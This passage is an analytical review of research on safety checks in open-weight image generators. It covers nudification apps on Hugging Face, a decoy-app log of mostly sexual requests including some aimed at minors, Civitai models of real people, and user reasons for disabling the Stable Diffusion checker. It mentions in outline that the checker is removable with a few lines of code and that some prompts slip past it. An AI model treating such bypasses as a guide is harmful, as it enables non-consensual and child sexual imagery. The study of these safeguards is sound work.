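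The same code could also show how often developers disable a built-in safety checker. When a developer loads Stable Diffusion 1 and turns its checker off, the instruction to do so is normally in the app's source. Bouchaud and Semenzin report only whether moderation was present, so their 97% combines developers who removed a checker with those who never had one. Counting how many of the Spaces that load a model with a checker turn it off would give an actual rate of disabling. That rate would cover programmers who publish apps, not users in general, but nobody appears to have a better one.

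### What the models did with a plain request

A missing check makes little difference if the model can't produce explicit pictures, so the researchers tested the models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face's default ranking put highest on 25 June. They gave each model a picture of a clothed woman, who was AI-generated to limit the harm, and a plain six-word request to undress her. Seven of the top nine models complied.

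The researchers did not try to disguise the request or get around a safeguard. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, notes that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, both closed services, refuse such requests.

Nine models are too few to estimate a percentage for image editors in general, and they were the most prominent ones rather than a random sample. The seven that complied are best treated as a minimum for that group, since the other two might have complied with different wording. Those two may have had limits trained into their weights, or they may just have been bad at the task.

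News reports, including TechRepublic's, describe this as a test of nine Spaces, but Bouchaud and Semenzin say they prompted the models that powered the Spaces. The difference matters because the code audit could have missed some checks. If the researchers sent their request through the apps, the seven pictures show that no such check was working in those seven apps. If they ran the models separately, the pictures show only that nothing in the weights prevented the edit.

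On either reading, most of the leading image editors evidently needed the check, although some models may not. This rules out one explanation of the 3%, that authors leave out the check because their models don't need it.

### What visitors asked for

No collection of real requests to Hugging Face's apps existed, so the researchers made one. They put up their own image-editing Spaces and recorded what visitors submitted. These Spaces never produced a picture and showed every visitor a generic error message.

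In one week, the researchers collected 1,081 unique requests in 33 languages. They used Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model that can interpret text and images, to sort the requests by type, and checked some of its answers by hand. It classed 73% of the requests as sexual. The rest were ordinary jobs such as removing a background or restoring an old picture.

The researchers give most of their other percentages as shares of the sexual requests, or of a smaller group, which makes them easy to misread. Europa Press reported that 73% of requests were sexual and 83% sought to undress someone, which can't be true if both are shares of the same total. The table converts the main figures to approximate numbers of requests and shares of all 1,081.

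| Type of request | Share as reported | Approximate number | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 | 73% |
| Sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person pictured | 83% of sexual requests | 655 | 61% |
| Sought to do this to a woman | 95% of the 655 | 622 | 58% |
| Targeted a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 | 4.9% |
| Not sexual | The remainder | 292 | 27% |

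The 61% is the most relevant figure for NCII, but it isn't the share of requests that would have produced NCII. Bouchaud and Semenzin say it is unclear how many of the people pictured were real rather than AI-generated. Some users may have uploaded pictures of themselves or of someone who had agreed. Only 3.6% of the requests involved a recognisable public figure, so if most of the others showed real people, those people were private individuals.

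The share involving children is less certain than the rest. A follow-up in August, *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), puts it at "up to 4.5%" of all requests. Rounding can't account for the gap between that and 4.9%, and the paper doesn't explain it. A program that estimates age from a photograph also makes mistakes, and a few errors noticeably change the share for so small a group. At either figure, a handful of obscure apps received about 50 requests in a week for pictures that would have been child sexual abuse material if the apps had worked.

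The 73% figure is more reliable. The researchers give no error rate for Gemma 4, but the true share would be below half only if nearly a third of the requests it classed as sexual were harmless. That seems unlikely, since most people who want a background removed say so in their request.

The share of requests targeting children in the decoy log was about 180 times the 0.027% that Civitai reported for its image generator, but the comparison is loose. Civitai counted what its filters caught, while a classifier sorted the decoy requests. Civitai's service also mostly makes new pictures from text, while every visitor to the decoy could upload a photograph. These differences could explain part of the gap, and another part probably comes from people avoiding a service they know has filters.

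### Requests are not people

To protect privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts, internet addresses or device details. They can't tell how many people made the 789 sexual requests, so the figure of 73% of requests can't be converted into a share of users.

The error message makes this worse, because people who get an error often try again with different wording, and removing duplicates would not catch a reworded request. If everyone with a sexual request tried six versions and everyone else tried two, the 789 sexual requests would have come from about 130 people and the other 292 from 146. People with sexual requests would then be 47% of visitors but would have sent 73% of the requests.

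Those retry rates are invented, and the true ones could be reversed. Someone restoring a photograph of a grandparent may be just as persistent. But the example shows how far the two shares can differ, and the log contains no data to correct for this.

Bouchaud and Semenzin argue that 73% is a lower bound on the share of explicit content that such apps process, because they did not advertise their decoy apps as suitable for it. This is convincing for apps that do advertise it, whose visitors must send a higher proportion of sexual requests. It is less convincing for ordinary image editors, most of which don't advertise it either. The decoys are a sample of that same sort of app, so 73% could as easily be too high for them as too low.

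The share may have come out too high. People with ordinary tasks will probably be satisfied with one of the well-known editors at the top of the list, so a new app with no reputation may get more of the people who have already tried several others without getting what they wanted. Repeated attempts after the error message could also have raised the share.

Other features of the experiment could have lowered the figure. The decoys told visitors not to submit personal information or content they had no rights to, which may have deterred some people from uploading a stranger's photograph. People looking for explicit pictures may also have gone straight to apps that advertised them.

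Nobody knows which of these effects was larger. If the requests were independent, the sampling error on the 73% would be less than three percentage points either way, so a longer log of the same apps would not help much. A log from an established, popular editor would help more, but only its operator could provide one. The 73% is a reasonable estimate for a few little-known image editors in one week. It is a lower bound only for apps that openly cater to explicit requests.

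The log is good evidence that a great many of the requests sent to a free, anonymous image editor with no known filter are ones a filter would be meant to block. The figure shouldn't be applied to everyone who makes images with open-weight models, because an image editor starts from an uploaded picture, often of a person, while most work in ComfyUI or AUTOMATIC1111 may start from text alone.

This also gives app authors a reason to leave the check out. If the decoys were even roughly typical, an author who added a strict check would turn away well over half of the requests, and popularity on Hugging Face depends on likes from visitors. There is no evidence that any author reasoned this way, and inattention explains the 3% just as well.

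### Hugging Face's reply and the August follow-up

Hugging Face's content policy already prohibited sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the web page that presents the study, contrasts this policy with "virtually no safeguards" against breaking it. That is a fair description of the apps' code, but the study did not examine how quickly Hugging Face removes an app after a complaint. Removal is also a kind of safeguard, though it comes after the harm.

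The researchers sent Hugging Face their findings before publishing them on 28 July, and included some of its feedback. They stress that they don't accuse the company of being the source of the tools. According to Europa Press, they want the platform to run central filters on the prompts and pictures that go into Spaces and on the images and videos that come out.

According to *Wired* reporting summarised in Senator Hassan's letter, Hugging Face responded by acknowledging a "gap" in the adoption of safeguards among some developers of image-editing tools and saying it was working on the problem. The company also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible.

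Hassan, the senior minority-party member of the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face on 30 July and requested answers by 20 August. She asked what review an image-editing Space went through before the public could use it, how many Spaces the company had found could produce NCII, and how many it had removed. She also asked whether it had ever tried platform-wide filtering and, if so, what had stopped it. The answers would show how much of the missing moderation Hugging Face could provide itself, but the company does not appear to have published any.

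On the same day, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reported that France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, had referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the French police service for reporting illegal online content.

In August, Bouchaud and Faddoul proposed testing apps automatically and built a prototype. The test uses existing open-source software to compare the face in the original picture with the face in the result, and separately judges whether the result is sexual. Detecting nudity alone would not be enough, because people also make explicit pictures of nobody in particular, or of someone who has agreed. An app that keeps the face and sexualises the picture can produce NCII.

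The Stable Diffusion 1 checker does only the second half of this. Comparing faces as well requires choosing another threshold. If it is too strict, the test misses a face that the model has altered slightly, and if it is too loose, the test treats two different people as the same person.

Bouchaud and Faddoul concede that the test has other weaknesses. It can't catch an app that makes sexual pictures of celebrities from a name alone, because there is no original picture to compare. A program that recognises celebrities could cover some of these cases. Ordinary nudity detection also misses some of what people asked the decoys for, such as sexualised pictures of clothed women.

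Bouchaud and Faddoul found that 83% of the 55 image-editing Spaces trending on the site used Gradio, a standard toolkit for building AI demos. Gradio gives almost every app an interface that other programs can operate, so one tester can send the same picture and request to all the apps that have one. The other nine or so Spaces might need individual attention. Bouchaud and Faddoul were responding to critics who had said that nobody could moderate Spaces automatically because each one runs whatever code its author wrote.

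This is a good answer to the critics, but it only partly addresses Hugging Face's objection. The company reportedly objected to filtering every request and picture as they pass through the platform, whereas the prototype inspects apps from time to time and leaves ordinary traffic alone. Regular inspection could be practical even if live filtering is as difficult as Hugging Face says. However, a developer could change an app after it passed inspection, or write it to recognise the tester.

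The prototype also avoids the main weakness of the June audit. It tests an app by the picture the app returns, so its results reflect any checker that loaded silently with the model or any filter at an outside company. Bouchaud and Faddoul say that it found "multiple" Spaces capable of undressing people, but they don't say how many it found or how many it tested. Those two numbers would give a measured rate of apps with no effective safeguard, which would be more useful than the 3%.

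Hugging Face has been inconsistent in removing harmful material after complaints. In July 2025, journalists sent it the addresses of models designed to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent, and it took down only some of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a similar pattern in November 2026 for language models with their safeguards removed. The company had removed one that its creator marketed for cyberattacks but left similar ones up, and it did not respond to questions about the difference.

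An EU ban on AI systems for sexual deepfakes took effect on 2 December 2026 (Euronews, *UE : l'interdiction des IA de deepfakes sexuels entre en vigueur*, 2026), giving app authors and Hugging Face a stronger reason to add checks. Nobody appears to have repeated the code audit since June, so it is unclear whether the share of apps with a check has risen above 3%.

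## Modified models on sharing sites

People can download derivative models from Civitai and Hugging Face that other users have already trained to make explicit pictures. Someone who does this may never switch off a safety check, so a count of changed settings would miss them. Their downloads leave a public trace, however, and most of the research has used Civitai. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) puts Civitai at about 3 million registered users and 12–13 million monthly visitors in November 2024.

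### What a downloaded model changes

Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, collected the records of 231,252 models on Civitai. Only 9,948 were checkpoints, complete models that can make pictures by themselves. The other 221,304 were adapters, add-on files that need a checkpoint to work. The best-known kind of adapter is the LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds a new subject or style to a model and takes little computing power to train.

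A LoRA leaves the model's original weights as they are and adds a correction to some of them. If *W* is the table of numbers in one layer of the network, the adapted layer uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where *B* and *A* are two much narrower tables, and training changes only those two. A layer of 1,000 by 1,000 holds a million numbers. If *B* is 1,000 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 1,000, the LoRA stores 16,000 numbers for that layer, or 1.6% as many.

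A LoRA changes what the model draws but doesn't affect the Stable Diffusion 1 safety checker. Someone who added an explicit LoRA to that model in Diffusers and left the checker on would get many black images. People who download explicit LoRAs and keep using them therefore probably have no working checker, but they may never have disabled one, because AUTOMATIC1111 and ComfyUI don't include one.

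A checkpoint replaces the whole model and often doesn't include the safety checker. This affects only people whose software would otherwise have loaded a checker.

Modified versions matter more for models such as FLUX.2, whose safety limits are in the weights. For these models, the closest equivalent to counting people who switched off the 2022 checker would be counting people who use versions retrained to remove the limits.

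### Models of real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted derivative models made to imitate real people, starting with those that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai. By December 2024, 34,439 models had the tag, and users had downloaded them 14,908,183 times since the site opened in November 2022.

Wagner and Cetinic reached nearly the same number using a different method. They counted the adapters that Civitai's records flag as imitating a real person and found 33,804, about 15% of the total. After merging models of the same person and dropping unclear cases, they were left with 16,078 individuals. Because two different markers gave such similar totals, a serious miscount is unlikely.

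The finding that 96% of these models depict women comes from a separate set of 2,083 models that imitate real people. Hawkins and colleagues identified them by searching Civitai and Hugging Face for models with Stable Diffusion, SD or Flux in their names, dropping those with few downloads, and labelling the remaining 15,349 by hand, using names and descriptions. Similarly, 97 of the 100 most downloaded models in the "Celebrity" set depicted women.

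Some of the people depicted were not well known. More than 1,000 of the tagged models also had an Instagram tag, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. According to guides the researchers found, 20 to 30 pictures are enough to train a LoRA, and one video advertised the training as taking 15 minutes.

It is harder to tell what people used the models for. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" but fewer than 0.4% "nude" or "nsfw". Civitai already banned explicit pictures of real people, so uploaders had good reason to avoid the more explicit tags. Hawkins and colleagues chose not to make any pictures with the models because doing so would have added to the harm. Their figures describe what uploaders advertised, which may differ a good deal from what users made.

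The downloads are also weak evidence of how often users disable safety checks, because a LoRA of an actress works with the Stable Diffusion 1 checker on as long as the pictures aren't sexual. Nobody knows how many of the 14.9 million downloads led to a picture that the checker would have blocked.

It is also unknown how many people made those downloads. If each person made five, there would be about 3 million downloaders, roughly as many as Civitai's registered users. If each made 100, there would be 149,000, or about 5% of that number. Uploading was very uneven. Of the 2,804 accounts that had shared a "Celebrity" model, half had shared only one, while one account had shared 975. If downloading was similarly uneven, a few people could account for much of the total. However, people also share files privately, and no site counts those copies.

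### Models with sexual titles

Hawkins and colleagues also recorded which of the 15,349 models had titles indicating sexual use. Those models are more relevant to safety checks because a working checker would block much of what they produce. The table combines the separate figures for Stable Diffusion and Flux. Downloads are monthly for Hugging Face and lifetime totals for Civitai, so the two sites' download shares are only roughly comparable.

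| Models | Share of models | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, sexual title | 4.3% | 10.4% |
| Hugging Face, real person | 3.8% | 1.2% |
| Civitai LoRAs, sexual title | 3.9% | 5.9% |
| Civitai LoRAs, real person | 18.5% | 11.9% |

On Hugging Face, models with sexual titles received more than twice their proportional share of downloads, about 703,000 a month. Many of the people who downloaded them probably used them without a safety check. But 41% of the downloads were of Flux models, which have no safety checker to disable in Diffusers, and the rest were of a mix of Stable Diffusion 1 and later versions. The figures can't show how many of these users gave up a check they would otherwise have had.

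The 10.4% is also a share of downloads of modified models only, because Hawkins and colleagues left out copies and compressed versions of the original models. Including the originals would make it smaller, perhaps much smaller. Around the time of the study, Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, almost half as many as all the modified models in the Hugging Face set combined.

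The sexual category is also slightly imprecise. Of its 619 models, 257 also imitated a real person, and the researchers often classed these as sexual because the person was an adult performer.

Searching by title probably misses many models that make explicit pictures. The search also skipped Civitai's checkpoints, including the site's most downloaded model, which had more than 1.5 million downloads by January 2025. That is about a tenth as many downloads as all 34,439 "Celebrity" models combined.

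Wagner and Cetinic searched the 40,000 most downloaded items on Civitai for training captions, which adapter files often contain. Among the models with available captions, about half had at least one explicit tag.

Half is probably too high an estimate of the share of models intended for explicit pictures, because a model can have just one explicit caption among hundreds of innocent ones. The 4% figure is probably too low. The site's ten most popular checkpoints mostly produced nudes when prompted with only the word "woman", so people who chose one for its style may have got explicit pictures without asking for them.

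### The rise in explicit pictures on Civitai

Wagner and Cetinic also measured what people posted. The share of pictures on Civitai that were NSFW rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. They collected the records of 40.6 million public pictures through the site's programming interface rather than taking a sample, so sampling error is not a concern. The choice of months and the definition of NSFW matter more.

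| Month | Pictures posted | NSFW share |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 26,789 | 41% |
| February 2023 | 65,916 | 51% |
| July 2023 | 324,691 | 50% |
| January 2024 | 817,261 | 59% |
| June 2024 | 2,968,333 | 79% |
| December 2024 | 5,539,773 | 80% |

Civitai was tiny in January 2023, and if the comparison had started a month later, the rise would have been from 51% to 80%. The share barely moved for most of 2023, climbed quickly until June 2024 and then levelled off. It rose even though the monthly number of pictures with the mildest rating grew about 72-fold over the two years, because the number of other pictures grew about 400-fold.

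*Civiverse* earlier found a rise from 56% in October 2023 to 73% in April 2024. This fits the table, but it isn't much of an independent check because Wagner and Cetinic also worked on that study and used the same ratings.

Those ratings are PG, PG-13, R, X and XXX, and the researchers counted everything above PG as NSFW. PG-13 covers revealing clothes, violence and light gore, so a picture of a bloody sword fight or of someone in a bikini counts towards the 80%. The technology news site 404 Media reported the study under a headline calling Civitai "mostly porn", which may be true, but the study's definition of NSFW is too broad to show it.

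The ratings come from Amazon's image-recognition software, other classifiers and human reviewers. Wagner and Cetinic cite research showing that such classifiers wrongly flag women more often than men. In a sample of the pictures, they found about six women for every man, so this bias could have raised the NSFW share. A change in how Civitai applied its ratings could also explain part of the steep rise in early 2024. The researchers used the site's ratings as given and did not test for this.

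The measured share of NSFW requests depends heavily on the definition. In a separate study, Ghosh and colleagues examined 4,847 "bounties" posted on Civitai from October 2023 to January 2025, in which users offer the site's currency for a model or picture. They counted a request as NSFW if any of its example pictures was rated R or above, which gave 43%. Adding requests whose text asked for explicit content, which they identified with a language model, raised the total to 48%. OpenAI's moderation tool, run on the example pictures, flagged only 23% of the requests with pictures as sexual.

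The NSFW share of bounties also rose, passing half of each week's requests by September 2024. This measure uses a stricter definition and different material, so it supports the view that demand for explicit content really was growing on the site. The market is still small, with payments averaging about six dollars, and a fifth of the requesters posted roughly half of the requests.

Customers asked for LoRAs twice as often as for finished pictures. Someone who pays for a LoRA can make any number of pictures with it on their own computer, where Civitai can't see them.

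Very few of the explicit requests openly concerned real people. Ghosh and colleagues found 323 bounties for models or pictures of real people, 289 of them of women, but classed only 24 as explicit, about 1% of all NSFW requests. The other 299 may still be harmful, since users can combine a LoRA trained on ordinary photographs of someone with one trained on pornography. Even so, a high NSFW share is poor evidence of abuse, because most of the explicit material people asked for seems to have been adult content depicting no particular person, which is legal in many countries and which Civitai allowed.

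It is somewhat better evidence of unfiltered use, but the records don't indicate whether any check was running. Some of the pictures may have come from Civitai's own generator, and those don't show what people do on their own computers.

People also choose which pictures to post. Wagner and Cetinic cite earlier research showing that NSFW pictures get more engagement on Civitai than others, which gives users a reason to post those and keep the rest private. The 80% is a share of the pictures posted on one site, and the share among all the pictures people made could be much lower.

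### Civitai's ban and the move to Hugging Face

At first, Civitai restricted models of real people in stages. In August 2024 it banned bounties for them, although Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests continued. In spring 2025 it stopped letting users earn money from content depicting real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

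Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced a full ban on 22 May 2025, removing every model and picture based on a real person, however mild, and giving uploaders a short time to retrieve their files. The company said it had to finish within the week to continue talks with payment firms. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that Civitai was about to lose its card processor and that users would be unable to buy the site's currency by card from 23 May. Civitai also blamed new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

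The site later deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. That is well above the 34,439 Hawkins and colleagues counted, but they also found that users were adding almost 2,400 a month by December 2024. At that pace, there would have been about 46,000 by the time of the ban.

Users had started saving copies before the deletions began. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that members of a Discord group had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The reporter identified these models using a list of deleted models from Wagner and Cetinic. About a tenth of the deleted models had therefore reappeared on one site within two months, and this is a minimum because the group was still uploading more.

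The uploaders gave the models uninformative names such as "Test model", which also makes them harder for researchers to count. In December 2024, Hawkins and colleagues found only 197 models of real people on Hugging Face. Their search relied on names and descriptions, so repeating it today would miss most of the newer models.

It was unclear whether the models broke Hugging Face's rules. Hawkins and colleagues quote a rule against content published without the consent of the people it depicts, and think that all the models of real people they found there probably broke it. 404 Media found that the policy banned sexual content made without consent but did not explicitly ban models of real people. By 404 Media's reading, a LoRA that imitates an actress is allowed until somebody uses it to make a sexual picture, which usually happens on a private computer.

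Some uploads clearly broke the rules on either reading. Transformer found dozens of models with explicit file names that mentioned female celebrities, and traced much of the collection to a few accounts. Hugging Face took down some of the reported models but did not ban those accounts, and the journalists soon found many more models from the same users. The company said its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and asked people to report any they found.

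404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that another sharing site, Tensor.Art, announced "temporary" restrictions on pornographic and celebrity models in 2025, also under pressure from payment firms. Such bans make it harder for newcomers to find a model, which may matter a good deal because few people look for an add-on that a program doesn't advertise. Copies that people already have still work, and users had downloaded Civitai's "Celebrity" models nearly 15 million times before the ban.

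Nobody appears to have measured whether the ban reduced the number of sexual pictures people make of real people, or to have published a comparable count of NSFW pictures on Civitai for any month after December 2024. A new count might be hard to interpret. Sogni, a competitor, says on its marketing page *The creator-first Civitai alternative* (2026) that Civitai split in April 2026 and moved its full catalogue and its adult content to a separate site. If so, the NSFW share on the original site could have fallen sharply even if people kept making the same kinds of pictures.

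## Removal guides and the reasons users give

Download counts show which models people chose, but not why they wanted to work without a safety check. Some people who switched off the Stable Diffusion 1 safety checker gave their reasons in forum threads and research papers, and a few wrote guides to disabling it.

### Guides to removing the check

The guides appeared soon after the public release in August 2022. By November, *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), a paper on making open models harder to adapt for harmful uses, cited tutorials on Reddit. According to its title, one tutorial showed how to remove the checks in five seconds. The change was a few lines of code, so a beginner could make it by following instructions.

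Many people needed no guide. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew wrote in autumn 2022 that people could already use the model "uncensored and unfiltered" without knowing how to code (*OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*). They also reported that someone leaked the weights a few days before the public release. Since the checker was a late addition to the code, some of the earliest users probably never had one to remove.

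Even well-informed users could be wrong about whether they had a safety check. Boykis, who had worked on content moderation and knew machine learning, wrote in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* (2022) that the version people downloaded to run themselves had no filter, unlike the one in Hugging Face's Diffusers library. In fact, the original code had included the checker since August. Answers to a survey asking people whether they had disabled the checker would reflect much of this confusion.

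Nobody appears to have counted or classified the guides to removing the checker, and there are no figures for how many people read or followed them. The nearest research concerns guides to making sexual pictures of real people. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) analysed 282,154 comments posted on 4chan between June and November 2025. Of these, 811 (0.29%) mentioned a guide on an outside site, and 3,659 (1.3%) came from "educators", the researchers' term for people who share tools and instructions or answer requests for them. These are counts of comments, so one popular guide could account for many of the 811.

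The researchers also listed the kinds of resources that users shared, reading posts until they found no new kinds. The list includes models, LoRAs, prompts, program interfaces, training pictures and advice on hardware, but has no entry for removing a safety check. *From Celebrities to Anyone* found links to only two complete guides in 3,661 threads from early 2026, and its outlines of them don't include removing a check. The guide to still images tells readers to install a program such as ComfyUI, which has no check to remove. Removal guides were useful to people running the original code or Diffusers in 2022, but by 2025 the people most determined to make abusive pictures seem to have had little need for them.

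Other kinds of guidance may still matter. Medeiros and colleagues could follow only the few 4chan users who posted under a name. Of the 71 who first took part in other ways and later posted their own pictures, 40 had exchanged posts with an educator before posting any. This fits the idea that teaching creates new producers, but people who were already keen to start would also be the most likely to ask for help.

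Some guides leave the checker in place. *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) mentions free and paid tutorials on writing prompts for explicit pictures, and notes that some prompts shared online produced pictures the checker missed. Someone who learned to write such prompts had less reason to switch the checker off.

### Harmless pictures that came back black

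The complaint that turns up most often in these threads is that the checker blocked something innocent.

In the best-documented case, Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues (2022, *RoentGen*) retrained Stable Diffusion to produce synthetic chest X-rays, which can help train diagnostic software when real ones are scarce. They disabled the safety checker because it had a high false-positive rate for medical prompts, but they don't report the rate. Two of the paper's authors listed an affiliation with Stability AI, the company that released the model.

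Not everyone who retrained the model for this purpose dropped the checker. Stomper10's *CXR_db_init* appears from its name to be another chest X-ray model, and its download still includes the checker's file. The training software seems to have saved the file automatically, so its presence doesn't mean anyone ran the checker.

An odder case comes from a forum for students of fast.ai's programming courses. The user who started the thread *Weird behavior with StableDiffusionSafetyChecker* was training a model on photographs of a toy cat. After the user changed the request from a toy riding a bicycle to a toy flying a plane, the checker blocked one of the results. The user disabled the checker, found nothing objectionable in the picture, and posted both the picture and the edit that removed the check. The post was both a complaint and a removal guide, which would complicate counting the two separately.

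Another participant suggested that the words in the request were close to those used for adult material. The checker doesn't process the request, so the words could only have affected the result by changing the picture.

Boykis had a similar experience with dolphins and could not work out which sexual concept the picture had resembled, because the black image doesn't show what the checker matched. In October 2022, Rando and colleagues published an online notebook that shows which concepts a picture triggers, and reported that some abstract images came close to forbidden concepts. But users whose pictures had turned black had no original to upload, so the obvious way to find out whether the checker had made a mistake was to turn it off.

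Users who called a blocked image a false positive without seeing it may have been wrong. CVPR Daily, a magazine for a computer-vision conference, reported in 2023 that the prompt "Asian woman" might unexpectedly return a black image. The prompt is harmless, but the model may still have generated an explicit image. *Towards Safe Self-Distillation* found that Stable Diffusion produced a significant number of explicit photographs from an ambiguous prompt that did not ask for nudity. In cases like these, the model is at fault and the checker is working correctly.

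Hardware faults may explain other complaints. In the thread *Potential NSFW content was detected in one or more images*, pventura1976 got a black image from every prompt, including the tutorial's example of an astronaut riding a horse. The user removed the filter and concluded that it was "too aggressive". A later comment quoted a warning that certain graphics cards produce entirely green images, which the checker might then have blocked.

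A checker that blocks everything is probably receiving broken pictures rather than filtering too strictly. *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022) reports that only 1.76% of more than 260,000 pictures came back black, some of them wrongly, such as pictures of a "System Clock".

Kelmeilia, in *Very strict NSFW censor*, had the same trouble with a picture of an astronaut on Mars and suspected the same cause. However, Kelmeilia's graphics card was from a different series than the one in the warning. Kelmeilia had also requested a picture 160 pixels wide, and Stable Diffusion 1 can garble pictures that much smaller than its normal 512. Kelmeilia reported that disabling the checker "worked". Neither user described the resulting pictures, so it is unclear whether the checker had been wrong about them or the pictures had been broken all along.

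False positives could be a common reason for disabling the checker even if they affect only a small share of pictures, because people make many pictures. If each picture had an independent 1.76% chance of coming back black, a user would have a 59% chance of seeing at least one black image in the first 50.

### A request to drop the check from a public demo

In the Hugging Face discussion *Safety checker is way too sensitive*, a user named Krebzonide complained that a Space kept blocking harmless pictures. Krebzonide had copied the Space without the checker to compare the results, and reported that the blocked pictures were innocent and nearly identical to one the checker had allowed. This is plausible, since two similar pictures can fall on opposite sides of a threshold. Krebzonide proposed a button for turning the checker off and offered to write the code.

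The Space's author refused because the model had sometimes produced explicit pictures in tests without the checker, and the author did not want people misusing the public demo. But the author added that "users are free to duplicate the space or download the model" for personal use.

Krebzonide lost very little by refusing, since the unfiltered copy already existed. The refusal protected the demo, where any visitor might come across an explicit picture. The operator of the AUTOMATIC1111 Space who warned that it would "not exist" without a filter was likewise protecting the Space. Neither was trying to control what people did with the model elsewhere, so neither refusal is evidence that the check restrains people who run their own copies.

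### Memory, speed, art and adult content

There appears to be no documented case of a user giving memory savings as the reason for removing the checker, though it would be a sensible reason given InvokeAI's warning about smaller graphics cards. People with small cards may have used AUTOMATIC1111 instead and left the check off.

The evidence on speed is also thin. The startup that asked how long the checker would take was considering adding it, not removing it, and Boykis called the process "amazingly fast". Speed could become a better reason to disable checks as newer, more capable ones appear. *ReVision* (2026), which describes a system that finds and repaints unacceptable parts of a picture, reports that detection alone took a median of 1.6 seconds per image with an open-weight model on a data-centre graphics card, and 7.2 seconds with a Google model running on Google's servers. A hobbyist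 making hundreds of pictures in an evening would notice either delay.

Objections to limits on artistic work are easier to find, though they often come from people who also want adult content. When Stability AI removed nudity from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, a moderator of a Discord community for AI-generated adult images objected that "An artist's brush is not blocked from drawing anything", according to The Decoder's *stable diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests*. The moderator may have been sincere, but the argument also suited that community.

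Artists have a real grievance. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) tested how image models handle artistic nudity, including new versions of Botticelli's *The Birth of Venus* and Michelangelo's *David*. One model moderated 83% of such prompts in some way. The audit covered newer systems, including Stable Diffusion 3 and Midjourney, so the figure doesn't measure how the 2022 checker treated paintings. But that checker made no exception for art, so someone who worked with the human figure would have regularly gotten black images.

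The evidence on adult content comes mostly from what people did. *Towards Safe Self-Distillation* asserts that many users want sexually explicit pictures but doesn't count them. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew noted that Reddit had recently banned several AI-generated pornography communities under its rule against non-consensual intimate media. These communities had formed and been banned within months of the release, so interest must have been strong from the start. The rise in NSFW pictures that Wagner and Cetinic measured on Civitai also suggests strong interest.

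No one in these sources says they turned off the checker because they wanted pornography, but that is very likely one of the main reasons. The checker is designed to block little else, so people who want explicit pictures gain the most from removing it.

### Who posts and who stays quiet

Forum threads are a poor guide to how common each reason is, because people with a complaint are much more likely to post than people who got what they wanted. Suppose 10,000 people turn off the safety checker, 1,000 because of false positives and 9,000 to make adult images. If one in 20 of the first group and one in 1,000 of the second start a thread about it, a researcher will find 50 threads about false positives and nine about adult content. False positives would then account for about 85% of the threads, though they were the reason for only 10% of the users. These numbers are invented, but the true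 posting rates are unknown and could easily differ by as much.

People who plan abuse have the strongest reason to hide why they remove safety checks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* singles out "highly motivated malicious actors" as a concern with open-weight models. Such people are unlikely to state their motives on Hugging Face, where each post carries an account name.

Users are much more open about what they want where nobody can identify them. Medeiros and colleagues counted 17,702 requests for pictures in 4chan threads devoted to sexual images of real people, and more than 95% of all the posts they studied were anonymous. Either site alone would give a misleading view of why people disable the safety check, because Hugging Face users complain that it blocks harmless images, such as pictures of astronauts, while the 4chan threads show demand for abusive pictures but contain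 almost no discussion of the check.

Threads also leave out people who give up. *Promptify* describes a laboratory study of 15 people, most of them new to image generators, in which a content filter was kept on. The filter repeatedly blocked one participant's images, and that person eventually dropped out. One case can't establish a rate, and the filter may have been right to block the images. But a novice whose images were blocked at home might also have quit without looking for a guide or posting a complaint.

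## Tests of what the check catches and what models produce without it

Many people who switched off the Stable Diffusion 1 safety checker complained that it blocked harmless pictures, but their complaints don't establish how often it did so or how many explicit pictures it missed. Researchers have measured both error rates by comparing the checker's results with people's judgments, and have also tested what open-weight models produce without a check. The miss rate matters because disabling a check that misses half of all explicit pictures changes much less than disabling one that catches nearly all of them.

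Two rates describe a checker's accuracy. Recall is the share of unsafe pictures that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe pictures that it flags:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}$$

Here *TP* is the number of unsafe pictures the checker flags, *FN* the unsafe ones it misses, *FP* the safe ones it flags and *TN* the safe ones it lets through. Neither recall nor the false-positive rate means much alone, because a checker that blacked out every picture would have 100% for both.

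### The Stable Diffusion checker's accuracy

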